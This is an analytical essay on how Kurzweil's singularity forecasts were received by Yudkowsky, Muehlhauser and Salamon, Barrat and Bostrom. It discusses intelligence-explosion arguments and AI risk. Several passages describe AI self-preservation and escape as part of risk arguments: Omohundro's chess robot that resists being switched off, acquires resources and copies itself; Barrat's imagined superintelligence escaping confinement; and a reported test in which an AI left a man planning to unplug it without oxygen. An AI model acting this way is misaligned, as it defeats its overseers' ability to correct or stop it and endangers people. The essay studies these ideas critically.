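Yudkowsky had tried to rescue the word "singularity" six years earlier, at the second Summit, in September 2007. About 600 people came to the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported that they discussed that question and whether an AI might turn the whole Earth into "computronium", matter rearranged for computing. Yudkowsky sat on a panel that questioned Kurzweil, and he gave a talk arguing that people were using "singularity" for three different ideas. He published the talk that month as an essay, *Three Major Singularity Schools*. For each school, Yudkowsky (2007) gave a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one.

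| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive | Kurzweil and the futurists John Smart and (with a question mark) Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from anything before | Only a mind as smart as a superhuman one could know what it would do, so that future is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
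| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than people can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges to a superhuman level | Good and Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky wrote that the three core claims support each other and that the strong claims tend to contradict each other. Kurzweil's books support the first point, because he holds all three core claims. He accepts Good's reasoning, he expects human life to change irreversibly, and in the opening paragraph of chapter 1 of *The Singularity Is Near* he compares the singularity to a black hole with an event horizon.

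To show the contradiction, Yudkowsky imagines someone who extends Moore's Law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. If Vinge's strong claim is right, this forecaster is trying to outguess minds far cleverer than his own. If Good's claim is right, he has the speed of progress wrong, because it will no longer depend on how fast human neurons work. Yudkowsky does not say whom he has in mind, but Kurzweil's 1999 book has a chapter on 2099.

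Vinge's strong claim is also a problem for Yudkowsky, who makes predictions about what lies beyond the horizon. He expects intelligence to surge once machines overtake people, and the result to be disastrous unless someone has designed the machines well. He can defend these predictions with the example he uses when discussing Vinge, the chess computer Deep Blue. An ordinary player cannot say where Deep Blue will move next, but can safely predict that it will win. If the same holds for a superintelligence, people may be able to foresee the result of a conflict with it without foreseeing any of the steps.

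The essay's label fits how Kurzweil arrived at his dates but fits his view of AI less well, since he too expected machines to improve themselves at a runaway pace, though some fifteen years after they first matched people. The two men disagreed about this delay, but a reader who knew Kurzweil only from the essay would think he had ignored Good's idea.

### When the designers run on the chips

Kurzweil drew his curves from a century in which human brains did all the designing and stayed much the same while the machines improved. Yudkowsky's main objection to extending the curves is that largely unchanged human brains will not always do all the designing.

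Suppose designers need a year of thinking to double the speed of a chip. As long as the designers are people, speed doubles every year. Now suppose the designers are programs running on the chips. The first doubling still takes a year, but the programs then think twice as fast, so the next takes six months and the one after that three. Since 12 + 6 + 3 + ... adds up to 24 months, any number of doublings would fit into two years. Physical limits would eventually end the process, but well before that, the old curve would have become useless for predicting dates.

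The answer changes a great deal if thinking is only part of the work. If building and testing the chips takes six months of the first year, and still takes six months however fast the designers think, then the doublings take 12 months, 9 months, 7.5 months and so on, but never less than six. Growth ends up about twice as fast as before, which is a remarkable increase but not an explosion.

Much therefore depends on what limits progress. Yudkowsky assumed that nanotechnology would speed up building as well as thinking, and an AI could also improve its own software without waiting for new hardware. Kurzweil could not easily dispute the assumption about nanotechnology in 2005, because he expected molecular manufacturing a few years before strong AI. Molecular manufacturing has not arrived, and AI has advanced quickly without it. This weakens the case for an explosion in hardware but does not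 affect the argument about software.

Yudkowsky returned to the question in a long 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He starts from Good's 1965 paper and asks how much more intelligence a mind gains from "cognitive reinvestment", which means using its intelligence to improve its own design. His earlier comparison with a nuclear chain reaction shows why the exact return matters. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 further ones of the same size, the process dies out after about ten improvements in total. If the average is 1.1, the process keeps growing, and the hundredth generation alone contains more than 13,000 improvements.

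Yudkowsky borrows a warning from the economist Robert Lucas that a pattern in past data can break down when the conditions that produced it change. That is a fair criticism of anyone who extends Kurzweil's curves past the point where machines do the research. But it also applies to Yudkowsky, because if the past is a poor guide, he has only indirect evidence about the new conditions. His main example is human evolution. Our ancestors' brains improved enormously in a few million years, with no sign that successive steps required more and more natural selection, so he infers that a designer might not run into steeply diminishing returns just above the human level. He also discusses a weakness in this evidence, which is that only a lineage that became intelligent could study its own history, so the climb may look easier than it was.

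Yudkowsky ended the paper by calling the subject an open problem, a much more cautious position than the strong claim he had listed himself under in 2007. His objection does show that we cannot tell from Kurzweil's curve how fast AI will improve itself. Whether the rise takes months or decades is a separate question that the paper leaves open.

### Muehlhauser and Salamon do without the curve

A year earlier, two of Yudkowsky's colleagues, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, had shown that much of the argument holds without Kurzweil's forecasts. In their chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), they argued that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow. They argued that this process could destroy everything people value if nobody controlled it, but would bring enormous benefits if somebody did.

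Yudkowsky and the institute believe, like Kurzweil, that machines may well surpass people this century, and they share his hope for what could come of it. But their argument does not depend on his dates of 2029 and 2045, or on computing power continuing to double on schedule. They also don't count on people merging with machines to keep the outcome good.

Muehlhauser and Salamon also measure intelligence differently from Kurzweil, whose date of 2045 comes from hardware alone. They adopted Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as optimization power, roughly how well an agent gets the results it prefers, divided by the resources it uses. If two programs play chess equally well but one needs only a tenth of the computing power, that one is ten times as intelligent by this measure. Because hardware counts as a resource, a machine that received ten times as much and did no better would have become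 less intelligent.

They also mention a condition from the philosopher David Chalmers, who suggested that AI will lead to an intelligence explosion if people create it by an "extendible method", one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Under this condition, the first human-level machine, which Kurzweil compared to a hundred people from a shopping mall, would not have to contribute anything to AI research. The engineers who built it could improve their method and build a better machine, and later machines could take over this work once they were able to.

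The definition measures how well an agent serves its own preferences, whatever they are, so a machine that very efficiently turned the Earth into paperclips would count as extremely intelligent. A forecast that machines will become more intelligent therefore does not indicate what their preferences will be.

### Prediction and influence

Yudkowsky had complained about this gap as early as June 2002. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had written on the same mailing list that Kurzweil was helping people understand the singularity and presumably wanted to nudge it in a better direction. Yudkowsky (2002) answered in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* that Kurzweil was interested only in predicting it. He wrote that whenever he had spoken with Kurzweil, the idea of influencing the singularity had met with "blank incomprehension".

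This was too harsh a description of Kurzweil's published views. In his reply to Joy two years before, he had called for ethical guidelines and oversight, and his site had carried the introduction to Friendly AI the previous year. By 2005 he had a long and expensive program for influencing what happened with viruses and nanobots. For AI, though, he offered only a general effort to strengthen good values in society, which he himself called vague. Yudkowsky had noticed a real weakness in Kurzweil's thinking but exaggerated how far it extended.

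Yudkowsky thinks influence matters so much because an AI will have only the tendencies its makers give it. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a book-length work for the institute, he argued that a machine would not be arrogant, competitive or rebellious unless someone had made it so, and that people who imagine a robot uprising wrongly assume it would have a human temperament. A machine would also lack empathy, and the reverence that Kurzweil's machines of 2048 feel toward their biological ancestors, unless someone had given it those traits. Children who grow up in a decent society usually acquire decent values because they are born with brains that respond to affection and approval, but a goldfish raised in the same household does not acquire them. If Yudkowsky is right, a machine that emerges from human society will share its values only if somebody has worked out how to make it respond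 to people as children do.

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that giving an AI most human values might not be enough. An AI that shared nearly all of them but lacked a dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. He therefore did not think trial and error in the market would work. In 2005, Kurzweil had reported Yudkowsky's warning that designers must get a self-improving AI right the first time, but he still recommended the open market.

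This argument is weaker when applied to AI systems built since, which learn a great deal about what people value from enormous amounts of human writing. Kurzweil can fairly claim this as partial support for his view that AI would come out of human culture. But Yudkowsky's concern remains, because a system can contain accurate information about what people value and still act on something else.

In 2023 neither Kurzweil nor Yudkowsky signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Kurzweil (2023), in *Statement from Ray Kurzweil, inventor, best-selling author and futurist*, called the criterion too vague and pointed out that companies or nations that paused might fall far behind those that did not. He also stressed what AI could do for medicine and energy. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that he had not signed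 because the letter asked for too little.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, went further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argued that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone, because developers can train an AI to behave well but cannot choose the goals it ends up with. They are nearly certain of this outcome but do not say when it would happen, and their argument does not depend on a date. Kurzweil, by contrast, is nearly certain when machines will match people and is hopeful about what follows.

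### Becker's objection to both camps

Adam Becker, a science journalist, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that Kurzweil's paradise and Yudkowsky's catastrophe rest on the same assumptions. Both men believe that machine intelligence can grow far beyond the human level, and that enough of it would bring almost unlimited power over the physical world. Becker thinks these ideas are badly supported and distract people from existing problems. Justin Hendrix (2025) listed "visions of AI paradise" among the dangerous and unscientific ideas behind the industry when he introduced an interview with Becker, *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*. A reviewer of Becker's book in Lawfare likewise wrote of a "loosely shared vision" that Yudkowsky, Vinge and Kurzweil had created.

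The institute's history gives Becker useful evidence. The institute used Kurzweil's book to raise money and gave him a platform for seven years. According to the 2005 Wikipedia article, copied in *Yudkowsky*, the institute also believed that a reliably altruistic AI was a more promising way to fight disease and poverty than any other project. Yudkowsky was promising something close to a utopia, provided people solved the design problem first.

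The best reply to Becker is that the case for AI risk needs fewer assumptions than Kurzweil's optimism. For Kurzweil to be right about the outcome, machines must become extremely capable and also keep human values through decades of rapid change. For AI to be dangerous, it is enough that machines become more capable than people at the things that bring power, and that their makers fail to control what they aim for. People can take that danger seriously without believing in immortality or smooth exponential curves. If Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns turned out to be false, his dates would lose their support, but Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument would be almost unaffected. Both views do assume that machines will become very capable, but sharing an assumption does not make it wrong, and the progress of AI since Becker's book came out has made this assumption harder to dismiss.

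But the reply supports the claim that superintelligence might be disastrous much better than the claim that it certainly would be. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the second claim. To defend it, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that a superintelligence would have the power and the motive to kill everyone, and that nobody could notice and correct the fault in time. Becker's doubts about how much power intelligence brings are a reasonable objection to that certainty, though they don't justify ignoring the risk.

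### How accurately Yudkowsky described Kurzweil

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay does not quote Kurzweil's books or give any of his dates, but it summarizes his view accurately. Kurzweil does believe that technology follows smooth curves and that people can use them to predict when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky's 2002 message is less reliable, because he was recounting private conversations from memory during an argument, and it claims more than Kurzweil's publications support.

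Neither text mentions that Kurzweil had written about catastrophe. This omission does no harm in the essay, because Yudkowsky is sorting ideas about speed and predictability and does not discuss his own fears either. The institute did better in its publicity, where it told donors in a notice about the book that Kurzweil was not entirely comfortable with the consequences of the singularity. Its press release for the first Summit also included him talking about how people would stay in control.

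That question seems inconsistent with Kurzweil's statement, published the year before, that superintelligence innately cannot be controlled. Yudkowsky does not cite the statement in the essay, although it would have helped his argument. If the most famous optimist in the field agreed that nobody could control a superintelligence after building it, choosing its goals beforehand mattered all the more.

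The 2007 essay covers only part of the disagreement between Kurzweil and Yudkowsky. They disagreed about how soon machines will improve themselves and whether a curve can reveal the date, but Kurzweil could have conceded both points and still expected things to go well. The angry message of 2002 comes nearer to the main disagreement. Kurzweil thought a good future was the likely result of a process already under way, while Yudkowsky thought people would get one only if they designed it.

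## James Barrat's Our Final Invention

James Barrat, an American documentary filmmaker, brought the worries of Yudkowsky and his colleagues to a general readership in 2013 with *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*. He has said that he did not originate most of the book's ideas. He added reporting, skill at telling a frightening story, and a famous opponent, Kurzweil. Danaylov (2013), in *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention*, introduced an interview with Barrat by calling the book the most thorough "anti-The Singularity is Near book" he had read. Barrat named chapter 9 after Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. He called chapter 10 "The Singularitarian", a label Kurzweil had already given himself in his own chapter title, "Ich bin ein Singularitarian".

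### Three interviews in 2000

In 2000 Barrat was working on a film for the cable channel TLC about the making of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, turns on the crew. He interviewed Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the novel. *Our Final Invention* (2016), a blog post about a podcast episode with Barrat, quotes his recollection of the three. Kurzweil and Brooks struck him as "casually optimistic" about sharing the planet with intelligent machines. Kurzweil told him that the robots would not come over the hill like alien invaders, "because they'll be made by us". Clarke said that "intelligence will win out" and thought it only a matter of time before machines dominated mankind.

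Danaylov writes that the interview with Clarke entirely transformed Barrat's views. Barrat's own accounts suggest a slower change. On page 2 of the book he says that he had been drunk with AI's potential and that skepticism then "slunk into my mind and festered". In WXXI's *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming* (2026), a television interview, he said he began the book in 2009 and first meant it as a kind of celebration, with the internet as a giant emerging brain. He kept returning to what Clarke had told him, and he noticed a habit among the AI experts whose lectures he attended. They would talk for 45 minutes about their work and then mention, in the last five, that it might destroy everyone. He called this the "five minute problem". (He presumably had in mind chapter 2 of the book, which is called "The Two-Minute Problem".)

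Barrat's memory of the interviews has shifted in other ways. In Smithsonian magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, an interview about the book, he said that Clarke expected a struggle people would lose but "wasn't specific" about it. He then gave his own argument that people steer the future because they are the smartest creatures on the planet, and that smarter machines would take over that role. In later interviews he credited this argument to Clarke. The change does not affect the argument, but it is a reason to be cautious about his impression of Kurzweil's mood. Kurzweil may well have been casual about HAL on camera, but his published reply to Joy, from the same year, took danger seriously.

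### The forecasts Barrat took over

Barrat disputes Kurzweil's optimism far more than his timeline. Several passages from the book quoted on Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes* rely on Kurzweil for the pace of progress. Barrat writes that in information technologies, each breakthrough brings the next one sooner. He repeats Kurzweil's estimate that by about 2020 people would own laptops with the raw processing power of a human brain, and adds, correctly, that they would not have its intelligence. In *A conversation with James Barrat*, a 2017 interview, he was asked when human-level AI would arrive. He answered, "I agree with Ray Kurzweil – about 2030," though he thought it could come as early as 2025.

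| | Kurzweil | Barrat |
|---|---|---|
| A laptop with a brain's raw processing power | Around 2020 | Around 2020, following Kurzweil |
| Human-level AI | Around 2029 | Perhaps within a decade (2013); about 2030, possibly 2025 (2017) |
| Superintelligence | Some fifteen years later | Shortly after human-level AI |
| People merging with machines | From the 2030s, and a reason for hope | Unlikely to make anyone safer |
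| The outcome | Good, unless a catastrophe comes first | Extinction, which is likely unless people prepare very carefully |

But Barrat explains the growth of computing differently from Kurzweil. He writes that computers improve because customers want better ones and chipmakers compete to supply them, building on what they already know, and that Moore's Law is not a law of nature like gravity. A chip held 2,300 transistors in 1971 and 2.6 billion forty years later, which is, by his count, about twenty doublings. Kurzweil also mentions markets, but he treats the trend as part of a much longer evolutionary process spanning five kinds of hardware. Barrat's explanation suits someone who wants to change course, because if demand and competition drive the growth, governments and customers can at least influence it. He told the 2017 interviewer that an informed public could force businesses to develop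 AI with safety in mind.

In *Our Final Invention*, 2045 is the year Kurzweil's singularity begins, but in the 2017 interview it is the average answer a group of AI makers gave when Barrat asked when machines would reach the human level. Kurzweil expects that in 2029. A few of the AI makers said 2100, and even fewer said never. Since "never" can't be averaged, the figure must leave out the most skeptical answers.

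Kurzweil and Barrat disagree sharply about how fast machines will improve after they reach the human level. Kurzweil compared the first human-level machine to a hundred people from a shopping mall and expected it to take until the mid-2040s to become something extraordinary. Barrat expects engineers to reach human-level AI by building software that writes better AI software than people can. A machine made that way would already have the skill it needs to improve itself, and Barrat says of the human level, "We will probably pass it at a thousand miles an hour." This is a good objection to Kurzweil's comparison, because a machine good enough at AI research to start improving itself need not resemble an average adult. It does not show that later progress will be quick, because that also depends on how much each improvement helps with the next and on how long it takes to build and test things.

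### "They'll be made by us"

Kurzweil's remark of 2000 contains much of his later case. He argued that machines will carry on what people value because people will make them. He gave the same reason in 2005 on page 420 of *The Singularity Is Near*, writing that AI will reflect human values "because it will be us".

Barrat's main answer comes from Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who argued in 2008 that a machine will develop certain drives whatever goal its makers give it. Suppose someone builds a robot that wants only to win at chess:

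1. The robot can work out that it will win no more games if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that.
2. More computing power would let it search more moves, so it has a reason to acquire more, including other people's.
3. Copies of itself would go on winning if the original were destroyed, so it has a reason to make them.

The robot behaves this way without being programmed to, because a machine can achieve almost any goal more easily if it survives and has plenty of resources. Omohundro lists four drives that arise this way: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. If he is right, "made by us" is little comfort, since decent people who only wanted a robot that played chess well could have made this one.

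Barrat's opening chapter, "The Busy Child", imagines a superintelligence that tries to escape from the isolated computer where its makers have confined it. He reasons that a machine that never ages has time to meet many threats, so it may remove some of them a thousand years early, and that it will always see people as a possible threat unless instructed otherwise. Omohundro's reasoning gives a machine a motive to resist being switched off, but it does not show that killing everyone would be the safest way to do so, particularly while the machine still needed people to run power stations and repair its hardware. Barrat also has to assume that the machine pursues its goal without limit and cares about nothing else, which its designers might be able to prevent.

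Barrat told WXXI in 2026 that experiments by the AI company Anthropic and others had since shown AI systems behaving as Omohundro predicted. In one, he said, an AI arranged for the man who planned to unplug it to be left without oxygen. The man and the danger were part of a test scenario, and Barrat said the AI had done this "in a toy way". Such results still show that a system can choose a harmful way to avoid being shut down without being asked to, which is the part of his argument Barrat most needs against Kurzweil.

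Kurzweil was also hopeful because he expected people to merge with the machines. In the Smithsonian interview, Barrat predicts that Kurzweil will be among those who try to refute him, and he responds to the idea of merging. He says that people are not reliably safe themselves, and that nobody knows how becoming far more intelligent would affect a person's ethics. People also have a biological basis for aggression that machines lack, so greater intelligence might be "an aggression multiplier". Hibbard had made a similar point when he asked which people the AI would be. Barrat adds that even the best-intentioned person might change as they became more intelligent.

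The objection is strong, but Barrat slightly misstates Kurzweil's view. He says Kurzweil held that a partly human superintelligence would "in theory" ensure safety. Kurzweil claimed less, since he had admitted in 2005 that nothing gives absolute protection against strong AI.

Barrat and Kurzweil also disagree about how the market will affect AI. Kurzweil thought in 2005 that an open market would help AI to reflect human values. Barrat agrees that demand will be enormous, and describes a virtual human brain for the price of a computer as the most lucrative commodity in history. But he expects the prize to make companies hurry and keep secrets, and to make armies weaponize each generation of the technology. Barrat has the better argument, because a slow and careful company can lose its market even if every customer would prefer a safe product. Kurzweil moved some way toward Barrat's view in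 2024, when he wrote that military competition could lead governments to neglect safety.

### Good's second thoughts

*Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from chapter 7 of the book, describes Barrat's trip to Virginia to learn about I. J. Good, who had died at 92. Good had opened his 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion by writing that the survival of man depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Because of this, Barrat had always mistakenly grouped him "with optimists like Ray Kurzweil".

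Good's friend and longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, then gave Barrat some biographical notes that Good had written in 1998 for an award ceremony, where nobody read them aloud. Good wrote in the third person that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings.

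In the same chapter, Barrat complains that writers who quote Good nearly always leave out his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Kurzweil also left it out in *The Singularity Is Near*. Barrat does not name him there, although doing so would have been one of his fairest criticisms.

The discovery about Good also shows that "optimist" can be a poor summary of a writer's views. Good had changed his mind completely, and even his original paper contained a warning that most people overlooked. Kurzweil remained an optimist, but his books also contain warnings that readers who knew only his reputation for optimism would not expect.

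### Barrat's charges and Kurzweil's pages

Barrat makes his harshest statement about Kurzweil in the Smithsonian interview. After describing the "rapturous" future in Kurzweil's books, he says that Kurzweil "anticipated only good things" from AI that matches and then surpasses people. If he meant their conversation in 2000, only the two of them could say whether he was right, but the statement is false of the books. *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, published the year before that conversation, listed self-replicating robots that harm their creators among the ways a species can fail. *The Singularity Is Near* ranked unfriendly AI as a greater danger than hostile nanobots in the section that begins on page 400, and on page 420 Kurzweil doubted that anyone could guarantee that an AI would have human values.

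A more moderate charge, close to Hibbard's, would be that Kurzweil gave the dangers of AI only a small part of his attention. Barrat's own five-minute problem can be used to test this. The passages on AI in Kurzweil's chapter on danger total about 700 words, or roughly five minutes of speech at an ordinary lecturing pace, so the charge is correct for AI. Kurzweil also called his own strategy vague, which Barrat could have cited in support.

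The charge would be wrong if it were about technology in general. Kurzweil's whole chapter would take around an hour and a half to read aloud, and it covers viruses, nanobots and the defenses against them in detail. Barrat writes about AI, so he didn't need to describe all this. But in the Smithsonian interview he uses phrases such as "chief apologist for advanced technologies", which are about more than AI. "Apologist" can simply mean someone who defends something in public, as Kurzweil does with advanced technologies. Most readers, though, will take it to mean someone who makes excuses for them, which is a poor description of Kurzweil, who wrote pages about ways that nanotechnology could kill everybody.

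The book also suggests that Kurzweil's followers resemble a religious movement. The critical review *James Barrat's "Our Final Invention"* (John, 2016) quotes Barrat's references to the "Rapture of the Nerds" and to a cultural movement "with strong religious overtones". Kurzweil's own writing gives the comparison some support. In chapter 7 of *The Singularity Is Near*, he writes that being a Singularitarian is a matter of understanding, not faith, but he also includes a dialogue with Bill Gates about what a new religion would need. When the Gates character asks whether this religion has a God, Kurzweil answers, "Not yet, but there will be."

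The comparison may explain why some people want to believe Kurzweil, but it has no bearing on whether he is right, and Barrat still accepts his date for human-level AI. John applies the comparison to Barrat, accusing him of also preaching a faith, one in which AI is bound to kill everyone. He lists a dozen or so passages that more or less assume disaster, and he thinks Barrat used the interviews to support a conclusion he had already reached. That is a little unfair, because Barrat's stated thesis is that extinction is likely "if we do not begin preparing very carefully now". But many of his asides omit this condition, and John is right that readers will probably remember the asides.

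In one of the passages John collects, Barrat is closer to Kurzweil, his opponent, than to some of his allies. On page 100, Barrat says that the idea of coding permanently safe goals into a system that keeps rewriting itself "just seems wishful". Kurzweil had likewise thought in 2005 that no purely technical strategy would work against a greater intelligence. Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed, because they thought a safe design was possible in principle.

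### What reviewers made of the contrast

Some of the warmest praise for Barrat's *Our Final Invention* came from people who already worried about AI. On the publisher's page, Muehlhauser, who was running MIRI when the book came out, calls it the best book yet written on the most important problem of the century. Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, compared it to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 warning about pesticides. Hibbard praised it for explaining the danger of mistakes in AI design to general readers. Muehlhauser and Vassar had reason to welcome the book, since it discusses MIRI at length. None of the three short endorsements mentions Kurzweil.

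Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, shared some of Barrat's worry but gave Kurzweil more credit when he wrote about *Our Final Invention* in Scientific American. He disclosed that he knew Barrat, that the book cited his research and that he was an unpaid adviser to MIRI. Baum welcomed the book as a counterpoint to *The Singularity Is Near*. He wrote that Kurzweil "does acknowledge the risks of AI" but has a "dangerously optimistic" overall tone that gives people the false impression that all is well. This is a fairer complaint than Barrat's "only good things", because Baum concedes that the warnings exist and objects to the impression readers take away. It is also harder to prove, since a reader of the opening chapters might come away reassured, but one who reached the chapter on danger might not.

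Baum's main criticism was that Barrat spent, by Baum's count, only about half a chapter on what anyone could do. Barrat therefore offered little more in the way of solutions than Kurzweil had for AI. His proposals in the Smithsonian interview are also brief. He wanted a partnership between governments and companies, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also liked Omohundro's idea of "scaffolding", in which engineers use AI they have proved safe to help build the next generation and prove that safe too. Finally, he called for an AI version of the biologists' Asilomar conference, which Kurzweil had cited with approval as a precedent in 2005. AI researchers held one in 2017, and Kurzweil attended.

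Berke (2016) reviewed books by Kurzweil, Barrat and Bostrom together in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the US Air Force journal *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. She wrote that Kurzweil "hardly addresses" whether the AI people build might destroy them, and that he thinks AI will only be used to help humanity. The Kurzweil book she reviewed was *How to Create a Mind* (2012), in which he argues that the human neocortex consists of many similar pattern recognizers in a hierarchy and that software can imitate them. She did not review his earlier book, *The Singularity Is Near*. Her description may be fair to *How to Create a Mind*, but an officer who read only her essay would have concluded that Kurzweil had never written about the danger.

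According to Berke, Barrat answers the question of when AI will arrive by saying that even a small chance of a threat to all humanity deserves more urgent attention than a likely but limited harm, such as a self-driving car injuring a pedestrian. A one percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts, on average, to 80 million deaths. Barrat can therefore use Kurzweil's forecast dates without depending on them. Berke also called the two men's books "complementary correctives", with Kurzweil's explaining how AI is coming and Barrat's explaining what might go wrong.

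Journalists made the contrast cruder. Miller (2013), in *Our Final Invention?*, introduced a radio interview with Barrat by calling Kurzweil "America's uber-optimist" and setting him against a "camp of worrywarts". He said he had read "chunks" of *The Singularity Is Near*. Miller said the worrywarts feared a toxic mix of AI, robotics, biotechnology and nanotechnology. Kurzweil discusses nearly the same list in his chapter on danger.

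In *Our Final Invention* (2014), a review of Barrat's book on the blog Quicksilber, the reviewer wondered whether human-level AI would prove harder to build than either Kurzweil or Barrat expected, and mentioned how often his internet connection failed. The doubt was reasonable at the time, but AI has since progressed so quickly that their shared forecast looks much less rash. That progress doesn't show whether Kurzweil's optimism or Barrat's pessimism about the outcome was right.

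### Barrat on Kurzweil since 2013

Barrat returned to the subject in 2025 with *The Intelligence Explosion: When AI Beats Humans at Everything*. He was gloomier when he discussed AI with WXXI the following May than he had been in 2013. He thought it was "practically too late now" and said he had stopped trying to sound measured because nobody who could change course was doing so. He also said that people who compare AI to an invasion by an alien race "have it exactly right", though Kurzweil had used almost the same image in 2000 to explain what AI would not be like.

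Yet Barrat spoke of Kurzweil himself more warmly than he had in the Smithsonian interview. He called *The Age of Spiritual Machines* "a profound book" and said it was part of the reading that first drew him to the subject. He listed Kurzweil among the authors he wished more people would read, though he noted that Kurzweil is "a big proponent of AI". He credited Kurzweil with observing that human brains are flatlining while AI improves exponentially. He also used Kurzweil's favorite illustration, the lilies that double every few days, to explain why politicians fail to see what is coming.

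Barrat then went beyond Kurzweil. He said that once a machine is as intelligent as a person, its intelligence will double every few days, or every few months at most, until it is a million times more intelligent than people are. A millionfold increase takes twenty doublings, which would take less than two years at one doubling a month. At Kurzweil's rate of one a year, it would take twenty years, so a machine that matched people in 2029 would be a million times more capable in 2049. Both men describe exponential growth, and their forecasts differ almost entirely in the doubling time. Barrat did not explain why it should shrink to days. The usual explanation is that machines will then be doing the research, but the lily example doesn't fit that explanation, because lilies double at the same rate throughout.

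### How fairly Barrat used him

Barrat reports Kurzweil's dates correctly but slightly changes his definition of the singularity. He describes 2045 as the start of a period *after* which technology will transform human life, whereas Kurzweil wrote that the transformation happens *during* the period (page 7). Barrat avoids the more common mistake of giving 2045 as the year when machines first match people.

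Barrat is least fair to Kurzweil on the subject of AI's dangers. He told the Smithsonian interviewer that Kurzweil anticipated only good things from AI, which Kurzweil's books contradict. It would have been accurate to say that Kurzweil gave the dangers little attention.

In the Smithsonian interview, Barrat warns that AI near the human level "won't be easily controlled". Eight years earlier, Kurzweil had made the stronger claim that superintelligence innately cannot be controlled. Coming from the best-known optimist in the field, that claim would have been useful to an author who wanted to alarm the public, but it would have spoiled the contrast between Barrat and Kurzweil.

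Barrat identified the real disagreement much better than Joy, who had given the merger of people and machines one short paragraph. Barrat recognized that Kurzweil's hopes depended on this merger, described it clearly enough for a newcomer to follow, and gave reasons to think a merged person might be as dangerous as a machine. Kurzweil's best reply would have been that he had never promised otherwise, but he would then have had to explain why he was still so hopeful.

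## Bostrom, Urban, Tegmark and Russell

Barrat gave Kurzweil most of two chapters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the blogger Tim Urban, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote four of the most widely read works on AI that followed, and each gave him a few pages or less. All but Urban have debated with Kurzweil in person. In January 2017 Tegmark moderated a panel on superintelligence at Asilomar that included Kurzweil, Bostrom and Russell. A brief mention leaves less room for misquotation, but it can still mislead a reader who knows nothing else about Kurzweil.

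### Three mentions in Superintelligence

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) names Kurzweil once in the main text and twice in the endnotes, according to its index. On page 2, Bostrom says that Vinge, and then Kurzweil and others, popularized the idea of a coming singularity, and an endnote cites Kurzweil's 2005 book. Bostrom then drops the word "singularity" because, he says, people have used it in too many senses and it has acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". He prefers "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence".

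Bostrom does not say that Kurzweil gave the word this aura, but readers will probably think so because the complaint directly follows Kurzweil's name. Kurzweil did contribute to the aura, although he had denied that the singularity was utopian.

Bostrom also says that he is not writing about exponential growth. He describes growth as having sped up in jumps, whereas Kurzweil draws smooth curves. He cites the economist Robin Hanson, who estimated that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Each change made growth roughly 150 to 250 times faster, so another of the same size would reduce the doubling time to about two weeks. Bostrom does not rely much even on this pattern, because he thinks the case for taking machine intelligence seriously does not need curves fitted to the past. Like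 Muehlhauser and Salamon, he therefore did not need Kurzweil's dates.

The two men also disagree about what happens after machines reach the human level. Bostrom compares progress to a train that "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station", while Kurzweil expects about sixteen years to pass between human-level AI and the singularity. Bostrom reports a survey in which the median expert gave a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years, and a 75 percent chance that it would within thirty. Kurzweil's estimate falls between those two periods. Bostrom thought superintelligence was more likely to follow soon after human-level AI than the experts did, so his view on this question was more unusual than Kurzweil's.

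### Bostrom's case against implants

The remaining mention is in an endnote to a section on connecting brains to computers. In 2001 the physicist Stephen Hawking recommended developing such connections quickly, so that artificial brains would contribute to human intelligence instead of opposing it. Kurzweil answered that this was "both reasonable, desirable and inevitable" and that he had recommended it for years. (Bostrom adds a "sic", presumably because "both" introduces three adjectives.)

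Bostrom doubts that implants will make anyone superintelligent soon. Brain surgery can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline. In one study, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a control group on verbal fluency, selective attention and verbal memory. Healthy people would accept such risks only for a large gain. This objection applies less well to Kurzweil's nanobots, which would reach the brain through its capillaries without surgery. Bostrom does not discuss them in this section.

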